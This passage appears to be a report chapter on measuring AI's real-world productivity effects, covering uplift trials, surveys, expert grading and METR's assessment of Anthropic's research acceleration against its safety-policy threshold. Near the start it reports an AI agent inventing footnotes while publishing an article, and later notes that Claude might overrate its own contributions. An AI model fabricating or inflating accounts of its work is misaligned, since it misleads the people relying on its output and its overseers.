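Few people can arrange a shadow evaluation, but most office workers can try something similar. Epoch AI proposes that people pick three tasks they do regularly, have the best AI agents attempt them, and judge whether they would use the results. They would then forecast when AI will succeed and repeat the test as models improve.

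One of Epoch's researchers tried this in February 2026, spending 30 to 60 minutes on each task. Claude Code built a working website for an economic model with more than forty parameters, but many of the website's predictions were far from the real model's. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article about a set of forecasts. After two rounds of feedback with about forty comments, the researcher still thought it would be easier to start again. Another agent copied the text of a finished article into a newsletter service but made up the footnotes.

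| Task | Chance of success by the end of 2026 | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Build the website | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write the article | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Publish the article | 10% | Mid-2028 |

He expected AI to master the website first, although he found writing articles easier. If his forecasts are right, ranking the two tasks by how hard they are for people would give the wrong order.

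This method takes few resources and addresses the question a worker has. It is much weaker evidence for anyone else, because one person chose the tasks, wrote the instructions and judged the results. He also put only as much effort into using the agents as he would in normal work, so a more skilled user might have got better results. Repeating the test would help, because one person's standards should be fairly stable from one model to the next. Epoch also wants economists, lawyers, mathematicians and others to try it, which could show whether failures like the invented footnotes are common across jobs.

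### When the work is too good to grade

Expert grading is easiest while AI systems make obvious mistakes. On GDPval, graders agreed most about the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell apart from a professional's. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index spent an average of 11 minutes judging each project, while people had taken an average of 29 hours to complete one. Eleven minutes is enough to spot a corrupt file, but perhaps not a subtle error in an engineering drawing. Mazeika and colleagues, who created the index, expect agreement to fall as AI systems produce more complex work. They suggest using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time, which would make the index slower and more expensive to run.

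Patwardhan and colleagues argue that GDPval scores need not reach a ceiling, because better AI systems could replace the professionals as the standard of comparison. But this wouldn't help graders who could no longer tell which of two excellent reports was right.

AI reviewers might eventually take over some of the grading. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' own AI reviewers accepted no drafts in about fifteen rounds of revision. But both papers were bad, so the study doesn't show whether those reviewers would have recognised a good one.

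Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) suggests submitting AI work to places where people already judge one another's work, such as academic journals and short-story contests. This has worked at least once, at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where the official judges marked AI systems' solutions by the same criteria they used for human contestants.

Peer review at research conferences would be a less reliable way to grade AI work. NeurIPS has twice had two committees review the same papers, and Kirgis and colleagues report that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. Developers can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the acceptances. Conferences could prevent this by requiring developers to register every AI-written paper in advance, but a single acceptance would still be weak evidence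 that a paper was good.

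## Field trials and what participants believe

Expert graders judge finished work, but most workers use AI for part of a job and finish it themselves. They may ask it the wrong questions, miss its errors, or spend more time correcting a draft than it saved them. They may also fix work that an agent would have gotten wrong on its own. An uplift trial measures the combined result by comparing what people achieve with and without AI.

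### How an uplift trial works

Every task has two possible completion times, Y(1) if the person may use AI and Y(0) if not. The effect of AI on that task is the difference between them. Nobody can observe both, because a programmer who has fixed a bug can't fix it again for the first time. Researchers therefore estimate an average over many tasks or people, called the average treatment effect:

ATE = E[Y(1) − Y(0)],

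where E stands for the average. If a coin toss decides who may use AI, researchers can simply subtract one group's average time from the other's. Without the coin toss, the people who chose AI might be the fastest workers, or they might save it for the easiest jobs.

The estimate comes with a confidence interval, a range that allows for the luck of the draw. If researchers repeated a trial many times, about 95% of their 95% intervals would contain the true effect. In small trials these intervals are very wide. Suppose that 40 people attempt a difficult task, 20 of them with AI, and that AI really raises the chance of success from 30% to 50% (invented numbers). The standard error of the difference between the groups is

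SE = √(0.3 × 0.7 / 20 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 20) ≈ 0.15,

and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 30 percentage points, to either side. Even if the trial happened to measure the gain exactly, the interval would run from −10 to +50 points. A trial of this size would find a statistically significant gain only about a quarter of the time. To raise that to 80%, researchers would need about 90 people in each group. When a trial of a few dozen people finds "no significant effect", a large effect may still exist.

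Researchers can learn more from a small number of participants by randomly assigning each task, rather than each person, to be done with or without AI. Everyone then does some tasks with AI and some without, so differences in speed between participants mostly cancel out.

### METR's trial of 2025

METR used this design in its best-known trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The trial was designed to avoid two weaknesses of earlier experiments, most of which had found that AI helped programmers a great deal. Some of those experiments used artificial tasks. In one, developers wrote a very simple web server, and AI made them 56% faster. Others studied real work but counted lines of code or the number of code changes. Those counts can rise without anyone getting more done, because AI may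 write wordier code or people may split one change into three.

Becker and colleagues recruited 16 experienced developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The projects were large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code, and had strict standards. Each developer listed real jobs the project needed done, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI for each job. Because the jobs were listed before the toss, access to AI couldn't change what counted as a job.

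Developers earned $150 an hour. On jobs where AI was allowed by coin flip, they could use any tool or none. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported how long each job took, including any changes colleagues asked for afterwards.

They completed 246 jobs, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Becker and colleagues measured the effect as a percentage change in time:

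S = E[time with AI allowed] / E[time with AI disallowed] − 1.

The result was +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%. AI had made the developers slower, which almost nobody had expected.

| | Change in time when AI is allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the work | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
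| Measured | +19% |

For a job that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers expected to need 76 minutes with it. Afterward they believed they had needed 80 minutes, but they had actually needed 119.

The raw averages made AI look worse still, with the AI jobs taking 34% longer. By chance, those jobs were also somewhat harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression, which in simplified form is

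log T = a + bZ + c log F,

where T is the time a job took, Z is 1 if the coin allowed AI and 0 if not, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The effect is then S = eᵇ − 1. A correction that moves the answer from 34% to 19% is a large one, but it uses forecasts that the developers made before the coin toss, so the result of the toss can't have influenced them. Other reasonable methods of estimation also found a slowdown.

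The developers were free to ignore the AI, so it probably slowed them down because they misjudged when it would help. Screen recordings of 74 tasks show that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They also slowed down more on the tasks they knew best, where they needed the least advice and the AI lacked knowledge that nobody had written down.

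Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five: over-optimism about AI, familiarity with the project, the project's size and complexity, unreliable AI output, and this unwritten knowledge. They warn that they have too little data to be confident about any one of them. Lack of practice with Cursor does not seem to explain the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used it before, but those developers slowed down by a similar amount, and the others showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours.

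The developers could tell longer jobs from shorter ones. Their forecasts of how long jobs would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with AI and without. But they could not tell how AI had changed those times. This makes sense because a developer who has just finished a job with AI knows how long it took, but can only imagine how long it would have taken without AI. Some also found working with AI less tiring, which could have made the work seem shorter than it was.

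The trial tested the tools available from February to June 2025, so it doesn't show how much AI helps programmers now. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour, and later models can work on their own for much longer. Even at the time, Becker and colleagues cautioned that AI might well speed up work on small new projects or on unfamiliar code. The gap of about 40 percentage points between what people believed and what happened is not obviously out of date.

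### Why METR could not simply repeat the trial

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. By February 2026 it had collected data on more than 800 tasks but had lost confidence in that data. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) published the raw estimates but warned that they were probably a bad measure of AI's real effect.

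| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the original developers, later trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits, later trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A minus sign here means that work took less time, but METR's notice calls the middle result "a speedup of -18%", which can be read as a slowdown. That probably explains why *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes the original developers' estimate as "essentially unchanged" when it went from 19% slower to 18% faster. Both later intervals include zero, so the raw data don't show whether AI helped.

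The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did told METR that they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20.

This can have a large effect. Suppose a developer has ten jobs that would each take four hours without AI. AI would cut the time by 10% on five of them and by 60% on the other five, saving 35% overall. If the developer submits only the first five, the trial will measure a saving of 10%, however carefully those jobs are randomised.

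METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to accept working without AI. It believes rising expectations of AI were the main cause of the refusals and the lower pay contributed. Some developers also gave up on tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers tended to abandon the longest tasks, the completed ones would understate how long work takes without AI.

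Timing was also harder, because a developer can start an agent on one job and do another while it runs. If she works on two jobs at once for two hours and records two hours for each, AI will look half as fast as it was. METR judged this less serious than the missing people and tasks, but the developers it affects are the ones who use AI most heavily.

Together, these problems probably make AI look less helpful than it is, and METR thinks its estimate is likely a lower bound. Based partly on conversations with developers, METR also thinks they probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but it calls its data only very weak evidence for the size of the change. The raw figures are therefore a poor basis for saying that AI barely helps programmers or that its benefit has grown by 37 points.

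METR considered several new designs. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to accept the rules. Assigning each developer to use AI on all tasks or none would stop people from choosing tasks based on the rules, but it would lead even more of them to refuse to take part and require a larger sample. Giving everyone the same task would remove the choice of tasks but bring back some of the artificiality that the 2025 trial avoided.

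METR has since tried a version of the last idea in which everyone gets AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a research note from the end of November, describes a pilot that randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing model further. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

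This design avoids the worst problem of the second trial, since nobody has to work without AI. But the 1.8 figure compares two models, so it doesn't show how much either one helps compared with no AI. If METR ran the same comparison for each new model, it could multiply the results to estimate progress over several generations, though the errors would multiply too. The pilot used one task with an unusually clear measure of success, and gains on tasks like that may be larger than on the rest of a researcher's work.

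### What surveys can and cannot establish

A survey doesn't require finding people who will work without AI, but it relies on respondents' guesses about how their work would have gone without it. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including engineers, academics and founders, how AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. METR also asked three versions of a question about how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

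AI can increase people's speed more than the value of their work, because it changes which tasks they choose to do. Suppose a researcher spends 30 hours of a 40-hour week on her usual work and ten hours using AI to build charts and dashboards that would have taken 90 hours by hand. She has done 120 hours' worth of tasks, so she can honestly report a threefold speed-up. But without AI, she would never have spent 90 hours on them. If they are worth as much to her project as 20 hours of her usual work, the value of her week has risen by only a quarter.

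The same difficulty arises when researchers study what people did with AI instead of asking them. METR (2026) used transcripts of work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to estimate how much time it had saved seven of METR's technical staff in January. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to 13 on the tasks where they used it. The note's author considers these figures a soft upper limit and thinks the real gain is substantially lower.

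METR found several reasons to doubt even the survey's lower figures for value. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They knew about the 2025 trial, which may have made their answers more accurate or too cautious. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. It also examined seven people who had reported gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

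Looking back a year later, the respondents put the gain in value from AI at 1.3 times for March 2025, when the developers in METR's first trial were taking 19% longer with AI. Both results could be right, because the respondents and the developers were mostly different people doing different work, and value isn't the same as speed. But the developers also believed at the time that AI was helping them, so the respondents' memory of modest gains is weak evidence that AI actually helped.

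Surveys are still worth running where nothing better is available. They are cheap, and an AI company can survey its researchers without asking half of them to give up AI. A survey can also show which tasks people hand to AI and where they don't trust it, which a single figure from a trial can't. If the same people answer the same questions every few months, their bias may stay roughly constant, so changes in their answers could be more reliable than the answers themselves. METR's survey doesn't provide such a trend yet, because its 2025 figures are from memory and its figure of 2.5 times for March 2027 is a forecast.

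METR recommends that companies ask about value, and that they ask managers or people who study productivity before individual staff. Another approach is to ask what people would give up to keep AI. The median respondent would have sacrificed 29% of a month's salary to keep it for that month. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher at the company said they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep coding agents for three months. If everyone on a team contributes equally, this implies that six people with agents are worth ten without them, or about 1.7 times as much per person.

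That figure is in the middle of the range of medians in METR's survey, but the agreement shows only that people in similar jobs have similar impressions. The question at OpenAI was hypothetical, and nobody had to give up any colleagues. METR suggests making the question real for some respondents by taking AI away from them for a month.

### Why a faster worker may not mean a faster company

Even an accurate self-report would describe one person. If AI speeds up a share s of someone's working time by a factor of k, and everything else takes as long as before, the overall gain is

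1 / ((1 − s) + s/k).

If an engineer spends 40% of her week writing code and starts doing it three times as fast, she gets through her week's work only 1.36 times as fast. Even if the code took no time, she would finish 1.67 times as fast, because the meetings, planning and testing that fill the rest of her week would take as long as before.

When AI speeds up a developer's work, her colleagues may become the bottleneck. *Vibe Coding* cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, a firm that collects records from software teams. By May 2026, individual gains had persisted, but code review time, bugs per developer and failures per code change had all grown several times faster than those gains. A developer in one of these teams could truthfully report that AI had made her faster, even if customers waited just as long for a product with more faults.

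Kwa (2026) estimates from Anthropic's eightfold increase in code that researchers had become more than twice as productive, but stresses that eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research. He also says that others at METR disagree with him. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their speed-up as high as 12 times, but METR considered the polls very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

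### A virology test and a laboratory trial

The software trials compare AI's effect with people's beliefs about it. In biology, researchers have compared a trial with a benchmark on much the same question, whether AI could help untrained people do potentially dangerous laboratory work.

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. That summer, the research group Active Site recruited 153 novices and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Over eight weeks, they attempted a series of basic laboratory tasks. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those without.

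These percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so one person more or less would have changed the result noticeably. A secondary estimate, for a typical task instead of the whole sequence, was that novices were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed with AI. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have reduced their chances by about a quarter or more than doubled them.

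The main result is evidence against a big effect, though not very strong evidence. Nine people completed the sequence, four with AI and five without. That split is about two and a half times as likely if AI makes no difference as if it doubles a novice's chance of success. Someone who initially thought these two possibilities equally likely should now give the doubling a probability of about 29%. A gain of 15 percentage points looks much less likely for the models of mid-2025, though a researcher who helped run the trial mentions it as the kind of result a future trial might find.

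So the trial didn't show that AI was safe, because it tested one route to harm, with novices, and AI might help trained scientists in different ways. Writing for METR, the same researcher notes that people may also be slow to learn to use the models well. Two in five participants never tried one feature that might have helped them. People with more practice, or with better software built around the same model, might have gained more.

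The virology test showed that o3 could answer experts' questions when they were asked clearly. It did not show that AI was dangerous, because a novice also has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it accurately, recognise good advice and carry it out by hand. Bean and colleagues found a similar gap in their medical trial, where models identified conditions well from doctors' descriptions but didn't help members of the public do any better.

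The virology test would have been more useful if o3 had failed it, because companies could use scores on such tests to help rule out serious risks while models did worse than experts. Once models passed, companies could no longer use the scores this way, and only something like a trial could show how much the knowledge mattered in practice. The trial surprised most of the experts and experienced forecasters who had tried to predict its outcome, and some of them lowered their estimates of the risk. It also settled an argument about how often novices succeed without AI, a rate that later trials will need for comparison.

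Staff time was scarcer than money for the trial, which took four people more than a year of concentrated work. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the virology test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, the set of biology questions that Open Philanthropy funded. Benchmarks are much cheaper to reuse, but that advantage shrinks if models beat them within months.

### When the model changes before the results appear

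AI companies released four new frontier models while Active Site's trial was running, so any result would have applied to systems that many people had already stopped using.

A model may also change during a trial. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies in fields such as biosecurity, cybersecurity, education and employment. They sorted the reported difficulties into nine groups and classed only one as specific to language models: a company can change the model, its safety filters or its tools without telling anyone. One interviewee was still planning a cybersecurity study when the model he meant to test began to refuse more requests, and he could no longer get the earlier version.

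Such an update can distort the comparison between participants with AI and those without if it reaches some participants before others. If it reaches everyone at once, the comparison stays fair, but the result describes a mixture of two versions of the AI. This risk grows with the length of the trial, so it is greatest for the long, realistic studies that would otherwise be the most informative.

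Paskov and colleagues' main remedy is for companies to guarantee researchers access to a fixed, clearly labeled version of a model until the study ends. This would make results easier to interpret, but not more current. It also depends on the companies' cooperation, and only one of the 16 people interviewed worked for an AI company.

Several other threats are familiar from medicine but harder to deal with here:

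- Participants without AI can often get it anyway. A patient in a drug trial would struggle to obtain the drug, whereas anyone with a phone can open a chatbot. Researchers can lend out restricted laptops, or hold an "amnesty" after the trial in which people admit to cheating without penalty, and then exclude their data.
- There may be no obvious comparison. Programmers had automatic code completion long before chatbots, and search engines now include AI, so "without AI" needs a precise definition that other studies can share.
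- People differ in how well they use AI, and they improve with practice. Researchers can train everyone beforehand, or make sure that each group has the same mix of beginners and regular users.
- Participants know whether they have AI, so their expectations may change how hard they try. Researchers can at least hide this from the people who judge the results.

Some of these remedies conflict. A short trial in a locked room prevents cheating and keeps the model fixed, but provides less evidence about how people would use AI over several months at work. One interviewee suggested a cheaper way to study real work. Companies often release a product to some customers before others because they can't supply everyone at once. If who gets it first depends on capacity or geography, researchers can compare the early customers with those still waiting. This comes close to a randomised trial and doesn't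 take AI away from anybody.

The interviews took place in July and August 2025, before METR's second trial ran into trouble, and the list of nine has no separate entry for people who refuse to work without AI. Most of the studies the interviews covered were in other fields, where such refusals may have been less of a problem. The problem will probably spread as AI becomes part of more jobs.

No remedy makes a trial fast enough to run before every release. The researcher who wrote for METR about the biology trial proposes running large trials about every six months and using benchmarks for models released in between. Each trial would test whether the benchmarks still predicted what people could do with AI, much as Schultzberg would keep running experiments on a sample of product updates. Researchers could also recruit participants continuously and add each new model to the trial as it came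 out. Relying on benchmarks between trials carries some risk, which is reasonable to accept only if a company can correct its mistakes. If a trial reveals a danger, the company can tighten the safeguards on a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one it has already released for download.

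## Records of real work inside AI companies

An AI company can learn how a new model performs at work long before anyone could finish a trial of it. Its staff use the model before release, and its computer systems record how many code changes people make, which jobs they give to agents and how those jobs turn out. These records take little effort to keep, and they can be informative because they cover real tasks.

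Outsiders usually see these records late or not at all. According to The Indian Express, by early November 2026 Anthropic had finished training three models that it had not released, the first in July. A company can use an unreleased model to help build the next one. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, therefore considers the day a model reaches most of the company's employees one of the most useful dates to know, and people who watch only product launches miss it.

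### What a company can count

The share of code that AI writes is the weakest of the common measures because it shows only who typed the code. Tom's Hardware reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic accepted into its software by mid-2026. But an engineer who describes every function in detail and then has Claude write it might work no faster than before, even though Claude writes all of her code.

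The amount of code is slightly better evidence, because it at least concerns output. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the company's eightfold increase in code "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa estimated from the same figure that researchers had become more than twice as productive, but had to assume that a line of code was as good and as concise as it was before 2025. If AI takes two lines to do what a person did in one, eight times as much code does only four times as much work.

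A company learns more from the share of changes that AI both writes and reviews. An engineer who reads every change can catch mistakes, but she also limits how fast the company can work. When AI reviews the changes instead, the company is trusting it with a decision that could break its products. However, the share depends on how cautious the company is. A reckless company could reach 100% with a poor AI reviewer, so the figure is much more useful alongside a count of the faults that reach customers.

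Success on the tasks that staff need done is more direct evidence of capability. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded on 76% of Anthropic's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In another internal test, Anthropic asks each new model to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic reported all these figures itself, without an audit, days after filing to sell shares to the public.

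The strongest measure is the rate of progress, meaning how quickly a company's models improve or how quickly the company finds ways to train an equally good model with less computing power. This rate reflects every bottleneck. If a company writes eight times as much code but its experiments are still limited by the same computers, its models won't improve eight times as fast. But the rate can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI, such as hiring, so it is much better evidence of whether progress has sped up than of why.

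Staff surveys are easy to add to these records but hard to interpret. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the staff survey it cited provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR's objections included the sample size, how coarse the questions were and how Anthropic had framed them.

People also disagree about what an answer means. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold gain as one that would leave Anthropic indifferent between keeping its AI and giving it up for staff who did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. Its author thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was worth that much. An employee who reports working four times as fast may be thinking only of the last thing she did with Claude.

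### Regular reporting and the reasons against it

Cotra's ranking of evidence, which included most of these measures, was part of an answer about what AI companies should have to disclose. She wanted companies to report regularly, because if they reported only when they released a product, the public would learn nothing about models they kept internal. For example, a company that had to report its best internal scores every three months would have disclosed the existence of a model like Anthropic's July one by the autumn.

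METR published its own list of questions in October 2026. It thinks the public needs to know how fast capabilities are improving, among other things, to judge the risk that people will lose control of advanced AI. The data that Anthropic gave METR between August and October shows what answering such questions takes:

- benchmark scores for internal models
- the efficiency of training methods over time
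- numbers of staff, and which staff were responsible for which advances
- computing power used for training
- code changes, and spending on AI agents
- surveys of how much AI helps each team
- documents about research that AI did on its own

Cotra expected companies to worry about competitors and investors. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that details of what was driving the acceleration were commercially sensitive, but that publishing them would also risk showing other developers how to go faster, which would make the dangers worse.

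This is a reasonable argument for hiding methods but a weaker one for hiding rates, because a rival that learns how fast Anthropic is improving still doesn't know how to copy it. Rivals can infer from a high rate that there is something worth finding, but Anthropic let METR publish its estimate of the rate. OpenAI and Google have also published how often AI succeeds at tasks inside their companies.

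### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether anything was likely to slow it down. They published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and received more data than they had expected, though Anthropic withheld a few things. They didn't ask to try the unreleased models, so they relied on Anthropic's scores for those.

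METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised the company's redactions.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. The conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, and METR is less sure about work that is harder to define.

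The main evidence it could publish comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how steeply scores rose before and after October 2025:

acceleration = (points gained per year after October 2025) / (points gained per year before).

The result was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. According to Brinsa, that interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Changing METR's assumption about how task difficulty is distributed could put the estimate anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. As with Epoch's own index, the apparent size of an acceleration depends partly on the choice of scale.

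METR found an acceleration of only 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been unusually low, in which case part of its later progress was catching up with competitors. Alternatively, Anthropic may have tuned its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors did.

Staff gave much higher figures for their own work. In Slack polls, where they voted with emoji, they reported on average that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gave the polls little weight because people had put little effort into answering and because an individual's gain is different from a company's, as Infobae explains.

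### What readers can check

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose only that evidence had been removed and whether its conclusions depended on it. According to Bot Mutiny, the things METR saw but could not describe included estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

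Readers can still check the scores of released models. According to Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours, the economist Karthik Tadepalli did this expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, and came away convinced. But Zvi Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at released models could argue instead that there was a single jump when Mythos arrived and no lasting change in the rate of progress.

The philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar objection. Mythos came from a much larger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-off gain. After allowing for that gain, he estimates that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast as before. In a made-up example, the index used to rise by ten points a year and then rose by 19 in a year. If five of those points came from the larger training run, the underlying rate was 14 points, or 1.4 times the old rate.

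METR is confident that training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not start to grow faster. That doesn't fully answer Ord, because compute can grow in large steps even if its average growth rate stays the same, and a large step soon after October 2025 would make the line look steeper for a while. The unreleased models are better evidence against a one-off jump, because their scores kept rising faster than the old trend. Only METR and Anthropic can examine those scores in full.

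Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that METR didn't rely mainly on the index, which is just the part of the analysis that Anthropic didn't redact. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the twice-as-fast estimate more seriously. But outsiders can't judge how much more seriously they should take it, and even METR and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine the redacted evidence.

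A different arrangement may leave outsiders less dependent on the company's choices. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access similar to that of its own risk-assessment teams. METR can publish its findings without prior approval, and Anthropic can redact only limited categories of information, such as customer data and some details of how models are built. The category covering model details could still be broad, since explaining why research has sped up may require explaining what has changed in the models.

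### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is twice as fast as before, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.8 times its earlier level. The 80% is a subjective judgement, and Anthropic's staff disagree about the share.

Part of the public case is that progress seems to have sped up around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part at first. Rodriguez says hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted.

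The interviews are mixed on how much of the acceleration came from AI. One researcher said that "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks", and that this had led to very promising directions. Another described experiments that people used to skip because each took a day or two to program. But one employee said hiring was probably the biggest reason.

*The Real World vs the Graphs*, by Naam, reports a rival explanation from the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Suppose every doubling of a company's research budget adds the same number of points to its index. If the budget used to double each year and now triples, the index will rise about 1.6 times as fast, even if AI does none of the research. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how ordinary budget growth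 could produce much of what METR measured.

METR's finding about training compute rules out only part of this explanation, because money also pays for researchers, data and the many small experiments that come before a training run. METR had figures on Anthropic's staff and computing power and still attributed most of the acceleration to AI, so its judgement deserves some weight, although it can't show outsiders how it separated the causes.

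Spending and AI also partly overlap as causes. If Anthropic spends $100 million on Claude agents that run experiments, an economist could correctly count the money as an increase in inputs, and METR could correctly count the agents' work as acceleration caused by AI. Imas and Garicano leave open how much of the gain came from AI, so their analysis casts doubt on the 80% figure without providing a replacement.

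Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, described in its September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, rates the company's research work by the degree to which Claude carries it out. Claude "led" less than 1% of the work in February and 26% in August, under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to assign the ratings, so the figures could be too high if Claude overrates its own contributions.

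The index measures how people and AI divide the work, so it doesn't directly measure how much faster the work gets done. If the shares represent working time, making Claude's 26% instantaneous and changing nothing else would make research only about 1.35 times as fast. AI would also have to speed up the other 74% to account for METR's estimate. Anthropic's staff likewise told METR that the gains come mainly from AI assisting people. METR concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though staff described "signs of life".

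### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, contains a threshold for AI that speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Rodriguez explains that by the time AI reaches that threshold, Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its AI development.

In its public risk report of August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the private report's leading indicators implied acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

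METR said the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the early warning threshold.

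Anthropic's estimates kept changing in the autumn. Mowshowitz reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical document Anthropic published with the model in September, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. The card for Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7 times. METR's index result was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

| Source of estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
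|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report, August | Less than 2 times |
| METR's calculation from an indicator in the private risk report | 1.97 times |
| Opus 5.5 system card, September | At least 1.5 times |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 times |
| METR's index result, November | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's index result with all developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, November | About 2 times (1.3 to 3) |

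These figures measure slightly different things. If the policy counts only progress that AI causes, METR's central estimates imply 1.8 times, just short of the threshold of 2. If it also counts progress from other causes, Anthropic had reached the threshold. Either way, the uncertainty is much larger than the gap between 1.8 and 2, so a policy that depends on the exact number will be open to dispute.

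Anthropic previously argued that it was below the threshold. Rodriguez reports that the company now says, in the latest filing for its share sale, that it has crossed the threshold, based on both the current pace and what it expects from its next models. Anthropic said it was evaluating the implications.

The models in the August risk report dated from 15 July, and METR published its doubts about them nearly four months later. Cotra's shortest estimate of the time society might have to respond was six months, and a four-month delay would use up most of it.

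### Success on real tasks at OpenAI and Google

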